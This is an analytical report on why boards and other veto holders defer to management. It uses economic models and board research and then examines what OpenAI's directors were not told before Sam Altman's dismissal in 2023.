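# Why formal veto holders defer in practice to the organizations they oversee

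## Formal authority, real authority and the decision to use a veto

In many organizations, somebody outside day-to-day management has the legal right to stop what management is doing. Company boards have this right, as do some trustees, accreditors and regulators. They seldom use it, and when they do, the decision does not always stand. In November 2023 the nonprofit board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days, large numbers of employees had threatened to leave, Altman had his job back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone.

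In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The review found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The puzzle is why using a valid legal power had so little effect, and why so many holders of similar powers never use them.

### What directors, trustees and reviewers can do

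A veto holder is any person or body with the formal right to block, delay or reverse an organization's decision, or to dismiss its leaders. Directors are the most familiar kind. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, and the board hires and fires the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. A nonprofit corporation, such as the one that controlled OpenAI in 2023, has no shareholders, so its directors owe their duties to the charity's purposes. Anthropic, a rival AI developer, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance investors' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects.

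These legal forms allow directors to do more but don't require them to do it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, describes the law in Delaware, where both organizations are incorporated. Under the business judgment rule, judges there do not second-guess decisions that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. Only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its stated benefit; the people it harms cannot. For a nonprofit, typically only the directors and the state attorney general can sue. A board is therefore fairly safe in law whether it refuses a profitable but dangerous plan or allows it.

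A trustee manages property for the benefit of particular people or, in a purpose trust, for a declared purpose. When the property consists of shares, the trustee exercises power by voting them. The trustee can choose directors, who can dismiss the chief executive, but has no direct say over products or budgets.

Outside reviewers are even further removed. Some hold a true veto. A regulator can block the sale of a new drug, an auditor can decline to certify a set of accounts, and an accreditor can withdraw the recognition a college depends on. Others, including many of the outside groups that test AI models, can do little more than report what they find.

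Nearly all of these powers are negative, in that the veto holder can accept or reject a proposal but does not write it. Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, describe this structure as a take-it-or-leave-it offer and find it in cases as different as a president considering a bill, a court reviewing a regulation and a superior ruling on a subordinate's proposal. If the veto holder refuses, she gets the reversion, which is whatever happens without an agreement, and that may be worse for her than the proposal.

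### Why an uninformed overseer approves

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) supplies the standard terms for distinguishing the right to decide, called formal authority, from effective control over decisions, called real authority, which someone without that right may hold. Its examples come from large companies, where shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those same executives often rubber-stamp whatever the divisions propose.

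Their model has a principal, who holds formal authority, and an agent, as with a board and its management. They can carry out one project or none, and at the start they can't tell the projects apart. Each project brings some profit to the principal and some private benefit to the agent, such as perks, career prospects or an easier life. If they do nothing, both get zero. For each party, at least one project is bad enough that neither would choose a project without knowing more about it.

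Both then investigate. The principal learns what every project would bring with probability E, and the agent learns it with probability e. A higher probability takes more effort. If the principal learns the payoffs, she picks her own favorite, which is worth B to her. If she learns nothing and the agent learns everything, he proposes his own favorite. That project is worth αB to her on average, where α measures how far their aims coincide and lies between 0 and 1. Her expected payoff is

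E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB − the cost of her effort.

The middle term covers the cases in which she has formal authority and he has real authority. She can choose a project at random, which loses money on average, refuse every project and get zero, or approve his proposal and get αB, which is more than zero. She therefore approves his proposal, even though she knows he chose it to suit himself.

The charter gives the principal the final decision in every case, but she may make few of the decisions herself. Suppose, for illustration, that E is 0.2 and e is 0.9. The principal then decides for herself in 20% of cases and accepts the agent's proposal on trust in 72%. In the remaining 8%, neither of them has learned anything and nothing happens.

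The principal chooses how closely to investigate. In the model, she investigates more when her stake is larger, when the agent's aims differ more from hers, and when he is less likely to be informed. Managers who seem able and well-meaning therefore get less scrutiny, which is sensible if the impression is right but a weakness if they helped create it. Close supervision also discourages initiative, because an agent who expects the principal to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects. Aghion and Tirole therefore distinguish rubber-stamping from a superior's deliberate choice to leave small matters alone to encourage initiative.

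Several ordinary features of organizations shift real authority further down. A principal with many subordinates has less time for each, and checks less thoroughly when a decision is urgent. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who get involved only when the annual report reaches them usually have to approve it. When several owners share the gains from checking, each may leave the work to the others, although a larger group can monitor better if checking becomes much more burdensome the more of it one person does. Principals who disagree may veto more often, or may let the agent play them off against each other.

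The result assumes that a project that suits only the agent is no worse for the principal than no project. That assumption fits many safety overseers badly. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole add a project that would do the principal real harm, and suppose that the agent can give her evidence about it that she can verify. She can then withhold approval until he has ruled that project out, so her veto works even though she has learned nothing on her own. An uninformed overseer therefore has reason to approve only where refusing is worse than a mediocre project, and has reason to wait for evidence where a bad project could be a disaster and management can produce evidence that can be checked.

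The basic model also leaves out resignation and any penalty for overruling the agent. The agent has no reason to quit, since the principal never makes a decision that leaves him worse off than if no project went ahead. In an extension, Aghion and Tirole let a project start without approval and assume that the principal loses something by reversing it. Even a fully informed principal may then let a bad decision stand, stepping in only when the loss from the project exceeds the loss from reversing it, much as a legislature can remove a president but only through impeachment.

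### A rule for using a veto

A simple inequality puts these considerations together. It is an illustration and comes from no published model. An overseer uses the veto if

s × p × H > C + k

where

- p is the probability, in the overseer's own judgment, that the danger is real;
- H is the harm that a successful veto would avoid if it is;
- s is the chance that the veto holds;
- C is the cost of the veto to the organization;
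- k is its cost to the overseer personally.

H, C and k are measured on the same scale, and the overseer bears C and k whether or not the veto holds. If H = 100, p = 0.3, s = 1, C = 20 and k = 2, the left side is 30 and the right side is 22, so she uses the veto. Any one of the changes in the table would stop her from using it.

| What changes | s × p × H | C + k | Veto? | A typical cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
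| Nothing | 30 | 22 | Yes | |
| p falls to 0.15 | 15 | 22 | No | Filtered information |
| s falls to 0.5 | 15 | 22 | No | Threatened mass exit |
| C rises to 40 | 30 | 42 | No | Mass exit, or a power that is all-or-nothing |
| k rises to 12 | 30 | 32 | No | Social ties and personal exposure |

Several small changes can also combine to prevent a veto. With p at 0.25, s at 0.9 and k at 3, the left side is 22.5 and the right side is 23, so the overseer does not veto, though none of these changes alone would have altered the decision. An overseer can therefore fail to act without any single pressure that an investigator could later identify as the cause.

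The value of p depends on what reaches the overseer, and management usually prepares the papers. Aghion and Tirole show why it may do so selectively. A subordinate who helps his superior investigate makes her more likely to learn enough to overrule him. He may still gain from helping if their aims are close, but if their aims are far apart he does better to keep quiet, so holding a veto can reduce the information an overseer receives. Employees lower down can fill the gap if they feel free to speak. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, raised this point in 2026 in a letter to the company's oversight bodies. They wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the handling of the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They are parties to a dispute, and fear among staff does not establish that any particular warning went missing.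 But their complaint is relevant because an overseer who estimates p at 0.15 only because a warning never arrived will approve in good faith.

Mass exit occurs when people the organization depends on leave, or threaten to leave, together. It lowers s, since the overseer may have to back down, and raises C, since the organization may not survive if she doesn't. With s at 0.5 and C at 40, she would need to be more than 84% sure of the danger before acting, compared with 22% in the original example. An overseer can also overlook the threat and so put s too high and C too low. For example, Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) reports that WilmerHale concluded OpenAI's directors had not realized that dismissing Altman would "destabilize" the company.

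An all-or-nothing power also raises C, because the only available measure is drastic. An overseer facing C = 40 will not refuse outright. But suppose she could order a delay that imposes a loss of 5 on the organization and avoids half the harm. The left side is then 15 and the right side is 7, so she orders the delay. Graded sanctions, such as a delay, a condition or a demand for more evidence, let a veto holder act in the wide range of cases where the danger is serious but refusal would be disproportionate.

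The overseer alone bears the personal cost k, while the harm H falls mostly on other people. k includes the awkwardness of opposing a friend, the fees, seat or reputation she could lose, and the legal bills she might face. Even if k is trivial to society compared with H, it can still decide her vote if it matters enough to her. For one director among several, s also includes the chance that enough colleagues will vote with her, so a lone dissenter may bear k without blocking the decision.

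Whoever appoints the overseer can influence all five numbers. They can choose someone who already thinks the danger is small, is friends with the chief executive or needs the income, and they can decide what information and which sanctions come with the post. Aghion and Tirole note that a principal might bring her subordinates' aims closer to her own through recruitment and training. Where management has a say in choosing its overseers, the selection brings their aims closer to management's before any particular decision comes up, so nobody has to pressure them later.

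### Deference, and how to read an unused veto

In this report, an overseer defers when it leaves a power unused that it would have used if fully informed and free of pressure. A board that studies a risk, finds it small and approves the plan has not deferred. Neither has a regulator that tolerates a real danger because patients would suffer more without the product. The harm that a veto would do to patients is a fact about the world, whereas threats from people who want the plan to go ahead are pressure. The two are sometimes hard to tell apart, since staff who threaten to leave may sincerely believe that the overseer is ruining the organization.

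From outside, deference also looks the same as successful oversight. In the original example, the overseer would refuse at p = 0.3. Suppose management expects this and adds a safeguard that lowers the probability of harm to 0.2. The left side is now 20 against 22, so she approves. This is an anticipated veto, a change that management makes in advance because it expects a refusal. If management instead adds no safeguard and leaves the worst test results out of the board papers, she may estimate p at 0.2 when it is still 0.3, and approve again. The minutes would record the same vote in both cases, as they would if the danger had been small all along and everyone had agreed.

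In the simplest model of the American presidential veto that Cameron and McCarty review, Congress knows exactly what the president will accept, so it never sends him a bill that he would veto. The president vetoes nothing, but his power to veto still changes the laws that pass. Cameron and McCarty conclude that the extent of veto power cannot be inferred from how often it is used. Vetoes occur only when there is some uncertainty, for instance when Congress misjudges what the president will accept. Managers who know their board well should therefore meet few refusals, whether the board is strict or lenient.

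The same difficulty arises with current events. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, and its head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as The Siasat Daily's *Amid safety and security concerns, OpenAI delays latest model* reported. The company may have reached the right view by itself, or its managers may have expected an overseer to refuse. The announcement fits either explanation, so it is not evidence that the oversight bodies caused the delay or that they were idle.

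Raw counts of vetoes also mislead because most decisions don't matter much. Cameron's *The Presidential Veto* reports 434 vetoes between 1945 and 1992, or about 2% of the bills Congress passed. Among very important bills in periods of divided government, when the president's opponents controlled at least part of Congress, the rate was as high as 20%. President Truman vetoed both a bill for the relief of one child's legal guardian and the Taft-Hartley Act, which reshaped American labor law after Congress overrode him, and a tally gives the two vetoes equal weight. A fair assessment of a board or reviewer has to start from the decisions that were both important and contested, and there may be very few of those.

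What happens to the proposals is better evidence. Cameron compared bills that a president had vetoed with the versions Congress passed afterwards. For each version, he estimated the point on a left-right scale that divided the yes votes from the no votes, and this point often moved towards the president's position. He also found that Congress commonly compromised after a veto threat. In an organization, the equivalent evidence is a series of drafts. If management adds tests, narrows a launch or drops a feature after learning of the overseer's doubts, the veto power is having an effect even though the overseer formally votes yes. If the overseer voices doubts but approves the plans unchanged, deference is the more likely explanation.

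Researchers can also count what Cameron and McCarty call "rolls", proposals that pass although the president opposes them. Rolls should be rarer when the president has a veto. Cameron and McCarty use this idea to test the claim that a norm of deference to the legislature once kept American presidents from using the veto except to protect the Constitution. If the norm was real, Congress should have rolled presidents more often before the norm broke down than afterwards. For a board, the equivalent evidence would be diaries, emails or testimony showing that directors opposed a plan they approved. This evidence would reveal overseers who gave way under pressure, but not those who never learned enough to object. To find the second group, researchers can compare what management knew at the time of the decision with what the board papers contained.

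Comparing overseers who have a veto with similar ones who lack it would be cleaner still, but every American president has had the power, so Cameron suggests studying differences between states instead. Boards and reviewers vary more in whether they have a veto, but the organizations they oversee vary too. Aghion and Tirole propose more modest measures of real authority: ask the people involved, see whom the decisions benefit, find out whom others in the organization court, or count how often superiors overrule subordinates, correcting for proposals that nobody bothered to make. That correction is the hardest step because an abandoned proposal may leave no trace. The internal records that would help tend to become public after a lawsuit, an inquiry or a disaster, so the best-documented cases are disproportionately ones in which oversight failed.

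## What research on company boards finds about appointment, friendship and dissent

Researchers have measured company boards more closely than any other veto holders. Listed companies publish their directors' names and start dates and their chief executive's pay and departure date, so economists can compare thousands of boards. The power they study most is dismissing the chief executive, which boards seldom do. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) classified about 2.5% of chief executives a year as dismissed in the S&P 1500, an index of American companies of all but the smallest sizes.

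Like any count of vetoes, this rate cannot show deference by itself. A better test is whether boards that the chief executive helped to choose react less to bad results. That is hard to establish because nobody assigns directors to companies at random. A troubled company may recruit stricter directors, and a simple comparison would then make strict directors look like a cause of trouble. Hermalin and Weisbach (2003) surveyed the research in *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* and found no relation between a board's composition and the company's performance. Composition did correlate with boards' decisions about replacing and paying the chief executive.

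### How success wins a friendlier board

Chief executives usually have some say in who joins the board, yet some boards still supervise them well. Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, explain this by modelling each appointment as a negotiation, open or tacit, between the existing directors and the chief executive. The chief executive's bargaining power depends on how much better he or she seems than any potential replacement, which the directors judge mainly from past results. A successful chief executive can get directors who will monitor less closely, while a new or struggling one has to accept more independent directors.

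An example with invented numbers shows why the directors might agree. Suppose a replacement would be worth 50 to the company and the current chief executive is worth either 80 or 20. When he is new, the directors think the two values equally likely, so on average he is also worth 50. If they investigate and learn which value is right, they keep him when he is worth 80 and replace him when he is worth 20, which gives an average of 65. Investigating is therefore worth 15 to them.

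After several good years, the directors put the chance that the chief executive is worth 80 at 90%. They now expect a value of 74 if they keep him without investigating, and 77 if they investigate. Since investigating would gain them only 3, they no longer have a reason to accept a cost of 10 to do it, as they once would have. They would also lose 24 if he left, so they have a good reason to give him the colleagues he wants.

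So a board can become weak without anyone behaving improperly or misjudging the evidence. This becomes a problem later if the chief executive starts to fail or the company takes on a new kind of risk. Boards change slowly, so the directors who have to notice are the ones he got appointed when things were going well.

### Directors who joined after the chief executive

Coles and colleagues measured this process directly by calculating the share of each board's directors who were co-opted, meaning they joined after the current chief executive took office. That share averaged 47% from 1996 to 2010. Stock exchanges and investors usually look at the share of independent directors, who are not employees and have no business or family ties to the company. The independent share averaged 69% and hardly changed over a chief executive's time in office, while the co-opted share rose steadily as new independent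 directors replaced the old ones.

The researchers then measured how strongly poor share returns raised the chief executive's chance of dismissal. On their scale, the link was 1.33 for a board with average co-option. It fell by almost two-thirds, to 0.48, when co-option was one standard deviation higher, or about three more co-opted directors on a board of ten. On a fully co-opted board it was 0.09, so dismissal barely depended on performance. The proportion of independent directors made no significant difference. Independent directors who had joined after the chief executive behaved like other co-opted directors, but boards with more independent directors from before his arrival reacted more strongly to poor returns.

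CEO pay was also higher at companies with more co-opted directors. It was about 22% higher when the whole board was co-opted than when none of it was, and an increase of one standard deviation in the co-opted share of the board was associated with about $345,000 more a year. Pay was not tied more closely to performance as co-option rose, so the extra money doesn't look like compensation for taking more risk.

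These tests compare each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between companies. They don't remove the effect of things that change along with co-option, such as the power a chief executive gains with time in office. Coles and colleagues therefore repeated the tests using only the part of co-option that time in office does not predict. Most of the results held, although in one demanding version of the tests the effect on dismissals was no longer statistically significant.

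Their best evidence on causation comes from a 2002 reform, when the two main American stock exchanges began to require a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short generally complied by adding new directors, who counted as co-opted because they arrived after the chief executive. The reform therefore raised co-option at companies that had not chosen to raise it. The researchers used companies that already complied to estimate the reform's other effects, then subtracted those effects.

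| Outcome when co-option is higher | Full sample | Test using the 2002 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Link between poor returns and dismissal | Weaker (1% level) | Weaker (10% level) |
| Chief executive's pay | Higher (1% level) | Higher (1% level) |
| Link between pay and performance | No clear change | No clear change |
| Investment | Higher (5% level) | No clear change |

The percentages are significance levels. A lower figure means that chance alone is less likely to produce so strong a result. The evidence that co-option causes higher pay is therefore fairly good, while the evidence that it protects chief executives from dismissal is weaker. Even the conclusion about pay depends on the assumption that the reform's other effects were the same at companies that had to change as at those that didn't. The reform also reduced the chief executive's role in nominating directors, so some of the new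 directors may have owed him less than earlier recruits had.

Companies often describe a dismissal as a resignation, so Coles and colleagues counted every departure before the age of 60 as forced. Some of those people will have left for better jobs. If such departures were more common at companies with co-opted boards, the link between performance and "dismissal" would look weaker there even if those boards were just as strict as others.

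### Shared backgrounds

The order in which directors and the chief executive arrived is only a rough guide to the directors' loyalty. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, searched the biographies of directors and chief executives at the hundred largest American companies by revenue between 1996 and 2005 for signs of a personal connection. They checked for shared military service, region of birth, academic subject and industry, and for attendance at the same university at about the same age. A director counted as socially tied to the chief executive if they had at least two of these in common, and a connection through a third person could count as one of the two.

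The researchers found an independent majority on 87% of the boards by the usual definition, but on 62% when they also excluded directors with social ties to the chief executive. Having a majority that met only the usual definition did not predict the chief executive's pay. Where a majority was independent in both senses, his total pay was $3.3 million lower on average (the sample mean was $12.8 million), and his pay and dismissal depended more on performance.

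The study cannot establish cause as research on the 2002 reform might, because no rule change or accident assigned friends to boards. A complicated company could need both an expensive chief executive and directors who know his industry. Hwang and Kim reply that the additional pay was followed by worse results, which a need for talent would not explain. Other differences between the companies could still explain the findings, and two people who were born in the same region and studied the same subject may never have met.

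Well-connected chief executives may also be worth more to a company. Engelberg, Gao and Parsons (2009), in *The Price of a CEO's Rolodex*, found that each additional connection to an executive or director at another company was associated with about $17,000 more in CEO pay. This premium was unrelated to several measures of how well the company was governed. The finding concerns outside connections, so it does not contradict Hwang and Kim, but it makes high pay for a well-connected chief executive poor evidence of a lax board.

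### Why a friendly board may learn more

There is also a serious argument for friendly boards. Directors both advise and supervise the chief executive, and both jobs depend on what he tells them. Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, point out that if he is open about a problem, he gets better advice but also makes it easier for the directors to intervene. A stricter board gives him more reason to fear being open, so shareholders can be better off with a board that is fairly sympathetic to him.

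Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chief executive gains 4 from good advice on a problem and loses 10 if the board overrules him. With a board that overrules him in 30% of such cases, his average loss is 3, so he tells it about the problem. With a stricter board that would overrule him in 60% of cases, his average loss would be 6, so he keeps quiet. If the strict board has no other way to find out, it never overrules him on these matters, and the friendlier board has more real authority. In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates withhold help for much the same reason when their aims differ from their superior's.

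Friendliness helps only up to a point, because a board that never overruled the chief executive would hear about every problem but have no control over him. The argument also depends on him being the only source of information, since directors who can question staff privately or commission their own tests can learn about a problem without earning his confidence. He must also find the directors' advice valuable, which he may not if they know little about the business.

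In *When are outside directors effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) tested whether outside directors do worse when a company is hard to learn about. They used the same wave of regulation as Coles and colleagues, comparing companies that had to add outside directors. Performance rose where information about the company was easy to get and fell where it was hard to get. Duchin and colleagues suggest that well-informed outsiders restrain managers, while badly informed ones can push a company into unprofitable decisions. These effects would tend to cancel out when averaged over all companies, which may be one reason earlier research found no relation between board composition and performance.

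Because regulators imposed the change, this is better evidence of cause than a comparison of boards that companies chose for themselves. But it comes from companies that had few outsiders before the reform, and they may have had good reason for that. It also doesn't test the disclosure argument directly. Outsiders might fail at a complicated company because management hides things from them, or because they can't understand what management shows them.

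### What directors do in meetings

All of these studies infer what boards do from what happens to the company. For *What do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011) had complete board minutes, a much rarer source, from 11 Israeli companies in which the state owned all or about half of the shares. They read one year of minutes for each company, dating from 2007 to 2009. The minutes covered 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings and included what each person said. Schwartz-Ziv classified 2,459 decisions and updates by hand.

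| What the minutes recorded | Frequency |
|---|---|
| Board voted fully against management's proposal | 0.9% of decisions |
| Board voted against it fully or in part | 2.5% of decisions |
| Directors' votes were not unanimous | 3.3% of decisions |
| Board had more than one option to choose from | 1% of decisions |
| Board asked for more information or a later update | 8% of issues |
| Board changed a proposal or took an initiative of its own | 8.1% of issues |
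| Board did at least one of these: opposed management, asked for more, took an initiative | 63% of meetings |

The first rows suggest a rubber stamp and the last suggests a more active board. Both are right, because a typical meeting covers several issues and directors need to speak up on only one of them to seem active. They were most active on audits, purchasing contracts and staff benefits. Boards opposed management on 4.5% of decisions about personnel and benefits, but on only about 1% of business decisions. One board spent parts of two meetings discussing which employees should get a company car and what type it should be, and then wrote a new policy. At another company, the chief executive chose a major strategic partner himself and told the board afterwards. The only approval he sought from the directors was for the legal paperwork, two meetings later.

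Some of the agreement may reflect bargaining before the vote, and the minutes partly support this. Directors often disagreed during discussion, but the minority then commonly voted with the majority. Boards also modified some proposals before approving them.

Two disputes over annual budgets show why votes alone can mislead. Both boards thought the chief executive's budget was much too large. One demanded a new budget with large cuts, and the researchers recorded a vote against management. At the other company, the chief executive replied that such interference came close to a vote of no confidence in him. The directors then approved his original budget, so the researchers recorded agreement even though the board had objected and given way.

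The second chief executive had turned a disagreement about spending into a choice between approving the budget and risking his departure. He had raised C in the earlier inequality, the harm a veto would do to the organization, without changing the budget. Unless directors are prepared to lose him, they can no longer use budget cuts as a graded sanction, and the only sanction left is the much more drastic one of replacing him.

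Requests for information also varied widely, from 1% of issues at one company to 21% at another. Two boards considered broadly similar, costly early-retirement plans. At the first, the chief executive gave a single cost figure without explaining what it included, and the directors approved the plan almost at once. The second board received a detailed breakdown and still asked which employees would qualify and whom the company would hire to replace them. It approved the plan at its next meeting, after seeing the answers. Both votes count as agreement, though only the second board knew much about the plan it approved.

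Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach described boards but did not test what makes them strict. They studied only 11 companies, with no comparison group, and the minutes they used omit private conversations, where much of the bargaining may take place. Their study still shows that high approval rates can arise even when the chief executive has no formal part in choosing the board. Government ministers appointed these directors, and the law barred the chief executive from sitting on the board, although he attended nearly every meeting. The directors approved about 97% of his proposals in full.

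### How much loss a board tolerates before it dismisses someone

The minutes also show that four of the 11 companies replaced their chief executive during the year or were doing so. In at least two of those cases, the board had pushed out someone who seemed to outsiders to be leaving by choice. One of these executives had stopped reporting the company's operating figures to the directors as the figures got worse. Over many months, the directors agreed among themselves that he was the wrong person for the job, and several told him so. He found a good job elsewhere, and the company publicly thanked him for his contribution. Studies that count dismissals from public announcements would miss one like this.

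Taylor (2010), in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, modelled a board that gradually learns how able its chief executive is and dismisses him once the expected gain exceeds the cost. The model produces as few dismissals as real boards do only if the average board acts as if a dismissal would cost shareholders at least $200 million. Taylor concluded that most of this is not a real cost to shareholders, and that removing it would raise the company's value by 3% if nothing else changed.

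*The Cost of Entrenchment* (The Fiscal Times, 2011) reports that direct costs such as severance averaged about $300 million per dismissal in the model. The remaining $1 billion or so was what Taylor calls entrenchment, the costs that directors feel and shareholders do not, such as the loss of a personal relationship. These two parts correspond roughly to C and k in the earlier inequality.

The figure can reach $1 billion even if directors' own discomfort is worth far less to them, because they bear little of the loss from keeping a poor chief executive. A director who owned one ten-thousandth of the shares would lose $100,000 if the company lost $1 billion. If she would give up $100,000 to avoid dismissing a friend, she would keep the friend in the job even if doing so lost the company $1 billion.

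Taylor's estimate depends heavily on his model, because he inferred the hidden cost from the gap between the dismissals the model predicted and those he could count, not from comparing friendly boards with others. If he missed some quiet dismissals, the estimate would be too high. He also leaves open whether shareholders lose overall, because they may have accepted a friendly board to attract a talented chief executive.

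A board may also keep a mediocre chief executive because replacing him is expensive, whatever its members feel about him. Nickerson (2013), in *A Structural Estimation of the Cost of Suboptimal Matching*, put the cost of switching to a new chief executive at 20% of the median company's annual earnings. He calculated that this cost lowers the company's value by 4.8%, mostly because poorly matched companies and chief executives stay together. However, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), using an approach similar to Taylor's, also concluded that boards dismiss far fewer chief executives than would be efficient.

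### Boards that answer to a mission

The share price gives directors of a listed company a running measure of the chief executive's performance. Most of the research is about whether boards respond when that measure is bad. A board with a social or safety mission may instead have to decide whether to oppose a chief executive whose commercial results are excellent but whose plans endanger other people. None of these studies examined that decision.

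In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, commercial success makes a chief executive difficult to replace, which gives him more influence over who fills vacancies on the board. This suggests that dismissing a successful chief executive for neglecting the mission would be harder than dismissing one for poor results. If the mission is to restrain growth where growth is dangerous, he has the most influence over the board when it most needs to be independent of him.

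The findings on co-option probably hold in direction for boards without shareholders, since directors can feel grateful to the person who helped them get a seat whether or not there are shareholders. The size of the effect may differ. Many nonprofit boards choose their own successors without a shareholder vote, but this differs less from listed companies than it sounds. Coles and colleagues note that shareholders almost always elect the candidates the company puts forward, so what matters in both cases is who draws up the list.

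The Israeli companies are the closest match to a board that does not answer to ordinary shareholders. Their directors had no financial stake in the company's value and received between $185 and $350 per meeting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect that directors with more money at stake would be more active. Mission boards often avoid giving directors a financial interest so that profit will not sway them. This removes one reason to defer but gives directors no reason to spend time questioning a budget. The comparison is loose, because Israeli law required these companies to operate as businesses.

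Outside directors at a company that develops advanced technology are also likely to find information hard to obtain, and Duchin and colleagues found that performance fell under those conditions. The result doesn't apply directly to a company with a public mission, since that mission can require a refusal that reduces profit. But a director who cannot interpret a safety test is as poorly equipped to protect the public as to protect investors, and making her more independent of management will not help her interpret it.

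The case for friendly directors is weaker on a mission board than in an ordinary company. It depends on the chief executive wanting the directors' advice enough to share information they could use to overrule him. He may well want advice on hiring or strategy, but he has much less to gain from showing them a test result that could delay a product, however friendly they are. A mission board therefore needs a way to obtain that result without him.

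## What OpenAI's directors were not told before November 2023

OpenAI's board had no such independent source in 2023, although few boards have had more formal power over a chief executive. OpenAI began as a nonprofit. After Elon Musk, a co-founder and its main early donor, left the board in 2018, the remaining directors set up a for-profit subsidiary to pay for computing power, and Microsoft eventually invested $13 billion. The nonprofit's board kept full control of the subsidiary. Its directors had no duty to earn investors a return, and they chose their own successors, so investors could not remove them. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call such directors "self-appointed mission guardians". They know of only one other company whose investors could not remove such directors, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

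By November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora, Helen Toner, a researcher in AI policy, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Dismissing Altman required a majority of four, so the three outside directors could not do it unless Brockman or Sutskever joined them.

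Most of the sworn evidence about this board comes from a lawsuit in which Musk accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charity's mission for profit. In May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, DW reported. The jury therefore never ruled on the merits, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

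### A launch, a fund and three safety reviews

Toner testified that she learned about ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, as she "was used to the board not being very informed about things", and she concluded that Altman had little wish to help the directors oversee him (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI*). Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, gave a similar account, saying that the whole board had objected to a launch "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*).

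The directors might well have approved ChatGPT if Altman had asked them. They had seen a demonstration of GPT-4, another OpenAI model, that summer, so they had some idea of what the technology could do. But because he didn't ask, they had no chance to request a delay or more tests, which are much easier to impose before a launch than after one.

OpenAI's directors learned who owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million fund that invested in young companies, because of a conversation at a dinner. In testimony reproduced in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), Toner said that founders and investors there had asked D'Angelo how the fund worked and whether it was fair to OpenAI's own investors. D'Angelo emailed the board to find out, and the directors learned from the replies that Altman owned it. They already worried that OpenAI was giving the fund's companies engineering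 help without any benefit to OpenAI's investors. Now they also had doubts about Altman's position, because he sat on the board as a supposedly independent director, meaning one with no financial interest in OpenAI, and had not told them he owned the fund.

Altman testified that he had held the position temporarily, for tax reasons, because he was the only executive without OpenAI shares. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered his testimony, report that he also said he never received any money from the fund. Even if that is true, it does not explain why the directors had to learn of his role through a question from outsiders.

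The disputes over safety reviews bear most directly on the board's mission. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint committee, the deployment safety board, that reviewed new models and features before release. Toner thought its methods had become only "somewhat less slapdash". But directors who could not judge a model themselves still needed to know whether the committee had approved it.

According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the committee had approved three contentious enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also did not mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. McCauley confirmed under oath that both matters contributed to Altman's dismissal, by answering yes to a lawyer's list of incidents.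 Her testimony is good evidence of what the directors believed but weaker evidence of exactly what happened.

The third dispute concerned a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. The evidence here is more direct, because the person who testified about Altman's disputed statement had heard it from him. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said Altman had told her that the legal department did not think a new model needed to go through the safety board, and that what he told her was false (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Musk's lawyers went further and claimed that Altman had released the model without a safety review, but Sutskever testified that he did not know whether the committee had reviewed it.

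David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, argued that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that he assumed the facts as Musk's lawyers described them, and that they paid him $1,500 an hour. But his argument does not depend on those facts. If a chief executive can skip a review whenever he expects a good result, the directors lose the check they need when he is wrong.

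### Arguments over seats on the board

Altman and the outside directors also disagreed about who should oversee him. In April 2023 he proposed that D'Angelo leave the board because Quora's chatbot service created a conflict of interest. Toner objected that the directors had already agreed that a director had to leave only if he was closely involved with a company training advanced rival models. Quora only used other companies' models. Brockman then gave a different reason, that D'Angelo's being both a customer and a director was making communication difficult inside OpenAI. Toner suspected the two men of looking for an excuse to remove a director who had begun to supervise them more actively. D'Angelo did have a conflict, since Quora's service also offered competitors' models, but Altman did not raise it until D'Angelo had become more active.

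The board could not agree on new members. It considered four AI safety researchers, while Altman generally proposed people with commercial startup experience. Toner said Altman had dragged his feet and contributed to the deadlock. In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, a successful chief executive uses his bargaining power to get friendlier directors, and Altman had just overseen one of the industry's most successful product launches.

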